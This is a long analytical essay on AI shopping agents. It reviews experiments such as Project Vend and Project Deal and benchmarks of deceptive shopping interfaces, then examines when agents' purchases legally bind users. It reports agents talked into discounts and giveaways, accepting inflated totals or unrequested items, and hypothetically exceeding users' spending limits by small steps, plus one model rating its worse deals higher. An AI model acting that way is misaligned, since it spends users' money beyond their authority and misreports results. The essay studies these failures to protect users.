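In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Here the agent was the seller, and the pressure came from buyers, who could come back and ask for more.

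Staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to negotiate lower prices for themselves, and Claudius gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

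This comes close to an escalating commitment, since earlier concessions became arguments for later ones. But Anthropic had no comparison. A fresh copy of Claudius might have given away a tungsten cube on the first day if someone had asked. Claudius may also have returned to offering discounts because its memory failed. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among Claudius's main difficulties.

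Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering, and it had to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting targets and approving financial decisions. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared over the second phase.

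The chief executive may have contributed little to the improvement. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up the whole price instead of part of it. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. It notes that the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model, which is a problem for any plan to have one copy of a model review another's purchases.

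Better instructions also reduced the discounts, but staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, which reduced them too. The drop therefore doesn't show how the newer agent would have handled the original pressure. The agent was still easy to persuade in other ways. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

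Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. This somewhat supports the idea that agreeableness causes escalation, although a shopkeeper has more reason to please its customers than a purchasing agent has to please a seller.

### What users noticed

A user who notices a bad deal can cancel it or stop using the agent, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people with worse deals didn't seem to notice. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, in interviews that took less than ten minutes. Their agents then traded on Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

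Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. To compare models, Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and belongings, but nobody carried out the deals. One used only Opus, and in the other two, each person was equally likely to be represented by Opus or by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. The median price was $12. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

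Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. This close match may be misleading because, if 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, bad deals for Haiku's buyers and sellers would cancel out in the average.

The other answers support the same conclusion, however. Satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly between the models. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for a ranking. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

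The survey had so few participants that it could have missed a modest preference for Opus, and someone may reasonably care more about getting a bicycle than about saving a few dollars. But these participants could compare four sets of results, while an ordinary user sees only one. Smaller losses would be even harder to spot. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, when DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers using weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. Asking the agent how it did may not help either, because GPT-4o rated its costlier deals slightly higher in Takenami and colleagues' experiment.

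Project Deal suggests that users can't be relied on to stop their agents from escalating, because someone who doesn't notice a poor first deal has no reason to prevent a second. The experiment doesn't show escalation itself, since its trades were separate.

### Costs that appear after the agent has chosen

Some websites show a low price at first and reveal the full cost later, a practice known as drip pricing. By then the agent has chosen a product but hasn't agreed to buy it. This makes drip pricing more like an escalating commitment than a single inflated price would be.

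In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested drip pricing and seven other ways of steering customers, including sponsored placement and preselected extras. They built nine imitation marketplaces and gave each task one product that was best for the user. All prices and product facts were accurate and available before purchase. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time without steering and 17.3 percent of the time with all eight methods.

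Drip pricing alone made agents more likely to buy the wrong product. In one set of 20 shopping tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning effort always bought the best product without steering, but only 83.3 percent of the time with drip pricing. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs with drip pricing, and in all 35 it bought the drip-priced product.

An agent might see the higher price and continue because it has already made its choice, which would be a commitment effect, or it might fail to take the higher price into account. Li and colleagues' evidence supports the second explanation more. They identified 23 runs in which an agent found the best product but then ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged an important fact. The most common mistake was confusing the listed price with the full price. A clearer test would make the agent write down the full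 price of each product before buying one. If it wrote the right figures and still bought the drip-priced product, failure to notice the higher price couldn't be the explanation.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, models sometimes bought a product without good evidence that it was suitable. In 60 percent of those cases, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, altered the order itself. In some runs an item nobody had requested, such as a donation, appeared in the cart. In others the total at checkout rose to 120 percent of the correct amount. When the agents had only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, all five went ahead every time they reached the altered page. Shi and colleagues then told them to check for extra items, compare the total with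 the individual prices, and stop if anything was wrong. The table shows how often they still went ahead:

| Model | Extra item in the cart | Inflated total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 26% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27% | 90% |

The percentages cover only runs that reached the altered page, so some are based on few cases. When the website added an item, the detailed rules also reduced GPT-5.1's rate of completed purchases from 53 percent with the general warning to 9 percent, even though the model sometimes removed the item and carried on.

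GPT-5.1 never stopped when the total was 20 percent too high, but stopped much more often when it was 50 or 100 percent too high. A seller might exploit this by raising the price gradually, since three increases of 20 percent raise it by 73 percent. Shi and colleagues tested only one increase per purchase, so it isn't clear whether an agent would accept each small step or eventually stop because of the total.

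Websites can also add subscriptions and other commitments. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested deceptive designs that included unrequested extras, unnecessary sign-ups and preselected premium options. On 600 generated tasks, the designs succeeded against agents 60 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. People did no better than the best agent on hidden costs and extras, which succeeded against people 54.5 percent of the time and against agents 50 to 86 percent of the time.

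Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower average of 41 percent when six agents each faced one deceptive design at a time. One of the designs added a warranty to the cart. Some designs that failed against an agent alone worked in combination with others. Because the agents met the combined designs together on one website, this isn't evidence that accepting one addition leads to accepting the next.

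In one of Cuvin and colleagues' examples, an earlier step affected a later one. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer. Later in the same task, it recalled the advert as a possible sign of a good product and bought that air fryer. When it had less room to reason, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. A rejected offer can apparently still influence an agent while it remains in the agent's history.

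Results are mixed on whether more capable models resist these designs better. Cuvin and colleagues found that the designs succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and 73.7 percent against the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, so it may often have failed before the design could affect it. Ersoy and colleagues similarly found that the agents best at completing tasks were among the easiest to deceive.

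The newer models Li and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern. With all eight steering methods in use, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7 percent of the time on low reasoning effort and 90 percent on high. But in a larger shop with 2,112 products, the high-effort version failed in all 50 runs because it stopped at the first of 88 pages.

Li and colleagues then gave the agent a written record of the user's request and a tool for checking its search and the facts before buying. Its success rate in the large shop rose to 80 percent, but only to 13.3 percent when they gave the same guidance as a prompt. As in Project Vend, a checking procedure seems to have worked better than advice.

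### Pressure during a conversation

Sellers can also pressure an agent through what they say. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) compares how 17 models deal with a cooperative counterparty and with one that uses a pressure tactic in the same situation. Urgency and appeals to authority changed the rate of breaches, such as disclosing a user's private information, by no more than one percentage point. Tougher bargaining had a larger effect, with lowball offers reducing what the benchmark counts as faithful success by 7 points and stonewalling reducing it by 9.

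Claims of scarcity can influence an agent's decision to buy. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, a low-stock message raised the rate of poorly supported purchases by an average of 12 percentage points when the agents had permissive instructions, and by as much as 40 points for one model.

A stubborn seller seems more likely to lose a sale than to pressure a strong model into buying. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, GPT-5.4 bought from an unyielding seller in only 6.64 percent of negotiations and never exceeded its budget. It may have given up too easily, since a smaller model trained to negotiate reached a deal with the same kind of seller in 40.04 percent of cases and scored higher on a measure that rewards both reaching a deal and saving money.

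*EvoEmo* (2025) argues that a buyer might resist a high-pressure tactic once but weaken as the seller repeats it over several turns. That would show the effect of persistence, not of an earlier agreement. None of these experiments isolates escalation, because none compares an agent that has already accepted a small deal with one offered the larger deal from the start.

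## When an agent's agreement binds its user

An agent's bad deal costs its user money only if the law holds the user to it. In the United States, the starting point is usually the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act is two decades older than AI shopping agents, but its definition of an electronic agent seems broad enough to include them. The definition covers any program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person's review.

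Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A contract normally requires each side to intend to be bound, and according to the commissioners' official comment, that intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine. A user therefore can't escape a broadband contract just by showing that no human read it. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the user can still object on other grounds, such as fraud. Australia has a similar rule about human review, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

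The commissioners regarded an electronic agent as a tool and started from the general rule that people are responsible for the results of the tools they use. But they also thought programs might one day learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if that happened.

### When the user's own agent makes the mistake

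Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper on a seller's website types 10 instead of 1, and the site takes the order without giving her a chance to correct it. She can cancel if she tells the seller promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract, but it covers only errors an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person".

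Now suppose the shopper asks for one item and her own agent orders ten. The comment on section 10 goes against her, because it limits the right to human error and treats a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error. She could argue that section 10 still applies because the comment on section 9 counts the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's actions, so the agent's error might count as hers. Courts don't have to follow the comments, but the one on section 10 directly addresses the question.

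The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that individuals may be able to avoid purchases by their agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This reading would give sellers and developers a strong reason to add confirmation screens, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 10 or the comment.

Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. It lets a user avoid the effect of an error if the user and the seller agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, only the user followed it, and the procedure would have caught the error. Ordinary shoppers rarely have such an agreement. The section also concerns errors in messages between the parties, such as an order for 100 items that arrives as an order for 1,000. If a seller talks an agent into buying a television bundle, the acceptance arrives as the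 agent sent it. The problem is the agent's decision to accept, so the user has to rely on other law, including the general law of mistake.

### Exceeding an instruction by small steps

Under the act, a contract can form without human review, but the act doesn't cover what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. For human agents, that depends on the agent's authority. Lawyers disagree about whether the same rules apply to software, but courts are familiar with them and may well apply them.

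Actual authority comes from what the user tells the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, under which an agent may take action "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations to the agent". This includes implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that instructions are often ambiguous, so even a careful agent has to interpret them.

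Suppose a user tells an agent to find home broadband for at most $50 a month, and the agent accepts four offers in turn:

| Offer | Monthly price | Did the user authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial month | $0 | Almost certainly |
| Twelve-month contract | $45 | The price, yes; the length is unclear |
| Faster connection | $54 | No, it is $4 over the limit |
| Television bundle | $65 | No, it is $15 over and includes more than broadband |

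A human agent who spent more than they were authorized to spend would have to make up the difference. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent who overspends by $50 owes that $50. An AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or the company that provides the agent.

The seller may be able to make the user pay by relying on apparent authority. This requires that something the user said or did led the seller to reasonably believe the agent was allowed to make the deal. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign contracts for new products. Her own word would not normally be enough, but the bar has made her its manager and lets her deal with suppliers. A user who gives an agent an account and a payment card does something similar, and the seller can't see the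 user's $50 limit.

A seller who raises the price gradually has a better claim to have believed that the agent had authority than one who raises it all at once. If a household that pays $45 a month suddenly orders a $450 package, the seller should suspect a mistake, but an upgrade from $45 to $54 looks ordinary.

The user could prevent this by telling the seller about the limit, since a seller who knows that the agent may not spend more than $50 can't reasonably believe that it may spend $54. But revealing the limit could lead to a worse deal, as buyers in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations often overpaid after revealing their budgets. As a compromise, the user could tell the seller what the agent may buy, such as broadband on a contract of no more than twelve months, without mentioning the price limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving the other side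 a verifiable record of what the user has delegated, which would make it harder to dispute what authority the agent appeared to have.

### Paying the first unexpected charge

A user can approve a deal afterwards even if the agent had no authority to make it. This approval, called ratification, binds the user as if the agent had had authority from the start. Conduct that reasonably shows consent, such as keeping and using what the agent bought, can be enough without a signature or an explicit yes. In July 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor reported a discussion in which Bridget McCormack, head of the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman considered how ratification could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate.

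If the user notices the $54 charge, sees that it is for a faster connection, and keeps using the connection without complaint, the user has probably ratified the upgrade. Ratification covers the whole deal, so the user can't keep the extra speed and insist on paying $45.

The case for ratification is weaker if the user sees only the seller's name and a total of $54 on a bank statement. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, and the statement doesn't show that the agent changed the package or extended the contract. But a court might count it against the user if they saw that the charge was too high and chose not to find out why. If the payment is automatic and the user never looks at the statement, the payment is hard to call approval. This may be common, since the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't seem to notice when they got worse deals.

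Paying $54 does not ratify the $65 television bundle, because a user can ratify only a deal that the agent has already made. But the payment can make the next deal easier to enforce. It widens the agent's apparent authority, because the seller can argue that the user knew about the last upgrade and paid for it, so it was reasonable to believe that the agent could agree to another. The payment could also widen the agent's actual authority, just as an employee whose manager has paid for two small overspends without comment might reasonably conclude that the limit is flexible.

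One payment is weak evidence of either, especially when the next purchase is of a different kind, such as television after a faster connection. If the user paid for a series of similar upgrades without protest, that would be much stronger evidence. The law can therefore have an effect like foot-in-the-door, with each accepted step making the next harder to refuse. The two effects could also combine. If the payment appears in the agent's history, it might make the model more likely to accept the next upgrade, although nobody has tested this.

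Objecting promptly protects the user against both. The objection should go to the seller, who then can't treat silence as consent, and to the agent, whose instructions it clarifies. A user who wants to keep the upgrade could say that this is an exception and that the $50 limit still applies to everything else.

Lawyers are now drafting contracts that make the deadline explicit. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer businesses several ways to deal with an unexpected action by an automated system. In one, the business using the system is bound by the action unless it promptly tells the other side that it doesn't want to be. The terms are a working draft and don't apply to consumers. Such a rule would be harsh for a consumer who rarely checks the agent's purchases.

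### Air Canada's chatbot and Quoine's trading platform

Two cases show how judges have treated programs that make costly mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 small-claims decision from British Columbia, the program belonged to the seller. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, which he said was the difference in price, and the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

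The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re*, an email to other lawyers about the case). The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

A user who blamed an AI agent for a purchase would probably get a similar answer. But the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract on Air Canada's behalf or had authority to change the fare rules. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the decision as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial.

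*Moffatt* may be more useful to users in claims against sellers. If a seller's chatbot falsely tells an agent that the user can leave a twelve-month contract at any time for free, and the agent signs up because of this, the user could cite *Moffatt* to argue for compensation. But Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself, whereas here only the agent would have relied on it.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, involved programs on both sides. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes what happened. A technical fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency trading platform off from outside market prices. Software belonging to a trader, B2C2, started using a fallback price that its programmer had set in advance. The fault also triggered forced sales from other customers' accounts at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 acquired millions of dollars' worth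 of bitcoin at a rate about 250 times better than the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they were void for mistake, because human traders would have seen that the price was wrong. The court disagreed, reasoning that the programs had no minds of their own and were deterministic, so they always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's, and the programs had done exactly what he wrote them to do. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

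The difference matters to a user whose agent agrees to pay $450 a month instead of $45. To get out of the contract because of a one-sided mistake, the user generally has to show that the seller knew about it or, in some places, should have known. If the seller is also using software, the majority's approach depends on what the software's programmer knew, perhaps months earlier and probably without this customer in mind. The user's case would be stronger if the seller had designed its system to profit from agents that misread prices. Lord Mance's approach would help the user more, because anyone looking at the bill could see the error.

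It is also unclear how the majority's approach applies to a language model, whose developer can't predict its answer to each offer. Neither approach offers much protection against escalating commitments. An agent that accepts $54 and then $65 may process both prices correctly, in which case there is no mistake about the terms for a court to correct, and the law of mistake doesn't undo a contract just because it is a bad bargain.

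### Rules for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 to address these cases, and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

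Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens this. The seller can't rely on an agent's action if two conditions are met:

- the user "could not reasonably have expected the action";
- the seller "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the user did not expect it.

The $450 contract could well satisfy both conditions. The $54 upgrade probably satisfies neither, since an agent shopping for broadband could believably buy it and the seller has no reason to think it would surprise the user. According to the guide, the test applies to each action at the time it happens. A seller could therefore move the agent from $45 to $65 in steps, none of which satisfies both conditions, although a single jump to the bundle might have looked more surprising.

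The earlier steps may even count against the user. The guide lists "practices established between the parties" among the factors that determine what the user should have expected, and a series of accepted upgrades could become such a practice. As researchers publish more about agents accepting inflated prices, it also becomes harder for a user to call the next example unforeseeable. But a seller who deliberately exploits that weakness will have more trouble denying knowledge that the user didn't expect the result.

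The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that proposes legal reforms, wrote model rules specifically for consumers and adopted them in April 2025. They have no legal force either. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), a digital assistant's action may not count as the consumer's own under article 22 if it departs from "reasonable expectations". That description focuses on the consumer's side of the deal, whereas UNCITRAL's test also depends on what the seller knew. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that the rules could be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably.

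Article 6 may better protect users against commitments that escalate in small steps. It requires suppliers to let consumers either confirm a purchase or object to it, unless the consumer opts out. A user who has to confirm the $54 upgrade at least learns about it before the television bundle arrives. But confirming would also remove most doubt about whether the user had agreed.

How a rule defines "unexpected" greatly affects how it treats gradual increases. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three definitions. An action can be unexpected because it falls outside the purposes or settings in the parties' contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from the limits the user set. Under the last definition, agreeing to $54 is unexpected if the user's limit is $50, however reasonable the increase looks. This would protect users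 better against small increases, but sellers would bear the risk of limits they might not be able to see.

### Whether agency law fits software at all

Under agency law, a human agent has to agree to act for the principal. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that language-model agents can't give genuine consent, and so can't enter an agency relationship. Gilbert + Tobin adds that the law requires an agent to be a legal person. Some have suggested making AI agents legal persons, which would satisfy this requirement, but the Canadian commentator Mortimer fears that companies would then use them as scapegoats.

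Stern and Greenwood avoid the problem by looking at the company behind the software. A provider that operates a shopping agent for its customers might itself be their legal agent. It would then owe them a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in their interests, and could be liable if it exceeded its authority. Whether a court would accept this depends partly on the terms of service, and a provider may prefer terms that deny such a relationship.

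Others would keep agency law and drop the requirement of personhood. Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, proposes treating algorithms as "constructive agents", so that courts could apply the rules on authority without pretending that the software is a person. Oliver thinks that agency law complicates the problem needlessly. In his view, someone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is offering to accept whatever terms it negotiates. Courts would then not have to decide what a program believed or intended, but the user would be bound by almost any terms the program agreed to.

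For purchases within the user's instructions, all of these approaches lead to the same result, and the user pays. They can differ when the agent goes over a limit that the seller doesn't know about. The likely results for the broadband user are:

| Approach | $54 upgrade | Sudden $450 contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool | User pays | User pays unless the law of mistake helps |
| Agency law | User probably pays, through apparent authority | User probably doesn't pay |
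| Open offer | User pays | User pays unless the law of mistake helps |
| UNCITRAL, with article 8 | User probably pays | User probably doesn't pay |

The choice of theory therefore matters most for large, obvious errors. Every approach tends to favour the seller when the overspend is small, and escalating commitments grow from small overspends. Agency law is still better for a user who has told the seller about the spending limit, because the seller then cannot reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it.

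*Law at the Speed of AI* summarises a different concern that Kolt raises about agency law. A principal's liability for harm that an agent does to others depends on how much control the principal has, so an operator might avoid liability by not controlling its agent. This incentive is weaker in contract cases, where authority depends on what the user said and did. A user who ignores the agent's purchases may even owe more, since silence can look like consent.

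In August 2026, a US federal appeals court overturned an order that had temporarily kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The court held that when an AI agent enters a password-protected website, the person who directed it there is responsible, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). This fits the view that an agent's actions belong to its user. But the case was about access to a website, and it did not settle when an agent's purchases bind its user. A user who sends an agent to a shop hasn't necessarily authorised everything it buys there.

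Proving what a user authorised may turn out to be as difficult as the legal doctrine. In November, speakers at a banking conference discussed who should pay when agents exceed their instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised.

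## Implied terms and what an instruction leaves unsaid

When a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute, a court can sometimes fill the gap with an implied term, which neither side wrote down. Courts rarely use implied terms to give a user whose agent has signed a bad contract a right to leave early or a cap on the price, because of how they decide what to imply. Similar reasoning protects the user more when applied to the instruction the agent received, since a short instruction leaves out nearly everything.

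### How courts fill gaps in a contract

The standard American example is *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), in which Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority of New York's highest court. Lucy was a fashion designer whose name helped sell clothes. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements and market her designs for at least a year, in return for half the profits. She then endorsed other products without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything.

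Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that the agreement implied a promise by Wood to use reasonable efforts, though Wood had not made one in words. Lucy had given up the right to sell through anyone else, and her only payment was a share of what Wood brought in, so she would have earned nothing unless he tried. Wood had also promised monthly accounts, which would have been pointless if he had no duty to earn anything.

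English courts imply a term if the contract needs it for "business efficacy", meaning that the deal wouldn't work commercially without it, or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. The usual test for obviousness is to imagine an officious bystander suggesting the term during negotiations. If both sides would have replied that of course it was included, the court can imply it.

The UK Supreme Court showed how strict these tests are in *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015). Marks and Spencer used its right to end an office lease on 24 January 2012, after paying rent up to 24 March. It asked for the last two months' rent back, or roughly £150,000 for one of its four floors. The lease didn't provide for this refund, and the court unanimously refused to imply a term requiring it. An implied term must be fair, but it isn't enough that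 the term is fair or that both sides would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it. In the leading judgment, Lord Neuberger thought it might help to ask whether the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without the term.

A two-year gym contract is coherent without a right to leave after four months, so a member who wants that right is in much the same position as Marks and Spencer. Price rises set out in the contract are no easier to escape. In *Arnold v Britton*, also from 2015, a lease for plots on a caravan park appeared to raise the tenants' payments by 10 percent every year, which doubles them in a little over seven years. The tenants argued that nobody could have intended this, and lost. The case concerned the meaning of a written clause, not a missing one, but a seller who writes the escalation into the contract benefits from both rules.

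American law adds a duty of good faith to every contract, which forbids each side from destroying the other's chance of getting what it bargained for. In *Lehman Bros. Intl. v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2013), the New York judge Marcy Friedman ruled that this duty can't cancel an express right. A financial company had ended nine contracts with Lehman's European arm because Lehman hadn't sent it certain reports. Lehman called this a pretext for getting better payment terms, but Friedman dismissed the claim because the contracts expressly allowed termination for that reason.

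She found that good-faith claims tend to survive when one side uses its discretion arbitrarily, or maliciously uses a right as part of a scheme to deprive the other side of the contract's benefits. The duty of good faith could therefore prevent an arbitrary increase if a gym may set next year's fee at its discretion, but a contract that fixes the increase at 10 percent leaves the gym no discretion for a court to control.

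New York's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (2014), part of its law on sales of goods, lets either side end a contract for repeated deliveries that has no end date. The side that ends it must give reasonable notice, unless the contract ends on an event both sides agreed to. This could help a user whose agent has placed an indefinite monthly order for coffee. It doesn't directly cover services such as gym memberships, and a coffee seller can avoid it by writing in a two-year term.

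### What the instruction permits

The gym's contract already contains the two-year term, so the user needs a legal reason to remove it. The instruction to the agent doesn't specify a contract length, so anyone who thinks the agent could agree to two years has to find permission for that in the instruction. A limit on the instruction therefore does more to prevent escalation than a term in the seller's contract. The limit also applies again at each step, even if each new contract is complete and workable.

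Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", according to the *Restatement*, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook. For example, a driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account.

The textbook also describes an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books. The agent may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In the case behind this example, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. By this reasoning, an agent can lack authority to accept a clause even if the principal never forbade it. A similar problem arises when an agent accepts a personal-training plan along with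 a gym membership.

The word "find" may limit what an agent is authorised to do. Under *Law v Roberts*, a 1964 Irish decision extracted in Legal Guide's *Deemed Authority*, an owner who asks an estate agent to find a buyer and names the lowest acceptable price has not authorised the agent to sign a sale. By analogy, an AI agent told to "find me a gym under $50 a month" should suggest gyms without joining one. But estate agents normally introduce buyers and leave the contract to the owner, whereas a user who has given an AI agent a payment card and let it complete purchases after similar requests may well mean "join" when they write "find".

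A limit on the agent's authority may not protect the user from a gym that didn't know about it and relied on the agent's apparent authority. According to the New York State Bar Association (2020), anyone who deals with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out how far its authority goes, but the gym could argue that a two-year membership is too ordinary to raise questions. The limit is therefore most useful before the agent signs, as a rule for what it should refuse or refer back to the user.

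### "Find me a gym under $50 a month"

Suppose that a gym near the user offers two memberships:

| | Monthly membership | Two-year membership |
|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $49 | $40 |
| Joining fee | None | $150 |
| Earliest exit | End of any month | After 24 months |
| Renewal | One month at a time | Another year, unless the member cancels in time |
| Least the user will pay after joining | $49 | $1,110 |

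Both cost less than $50 a month, and an agent that compares only monthly prices will choose the second.

The joining fee isn't clearly forbidden, because "a month" most naturally describes the regular payment. An agent might spread the fee over the contract to fit it into the budget. The average would be $46.25 a month over two years, which is within the limit, but $52.50 over one year, which is not. The fee would be acceptable only if the contract lasted more than 15 months, so this method gives the agent a reason to commit the user for longer. It is better to consider the fee separately. If every suitable gym charged one, paying it would be incidental to joining, like the driver's petrol, but here it isn't incidental because the user can join without it.

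The two-year term is harder to justify. Someone who stays for the whole two years saves $66 compared with paying monthly. Someone who stops after four months pays $1,110 instead of $196, a loss of $914. If those are the only two possibilities and *p* is the chance of staying, the longer contract is worthwhile only if

66*p* > 914(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 93 percent. An agent that knows nothing about the user's habits can't be that confident. If the user has belonged to the same gym for ten years, the two-year contract might be a sensible suggestion, though the agent should still ask.

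Automatic renewal can help or harm the user. A monthly membership that renews is probably what the user wants, since they would otherwise have to rejoin twelve times a year. Renewal for another year adds $480 and a deadline the user may forget. Long renewals are not new; Wood's contract with Lucy renewed every year unless someone gave 90 days' notice. But permission to join doesn't imply permission to renew forever. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the user has moved to another city, the agent should cancel or ask before the renewal date.

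The most reasonable reading is that the agent needs the user's approval for the two-year membership but may sign up for the monthly one, if "find" includes signing up at all.

### Default limits for an agent

A developer could turn this reading into limits that apply unless the user changes them:

- **Total cost:** the agent adds up what the user would still owe after changing their mind the next day. It asks if this is more than three months of the stated budget, or $150 for the gym.
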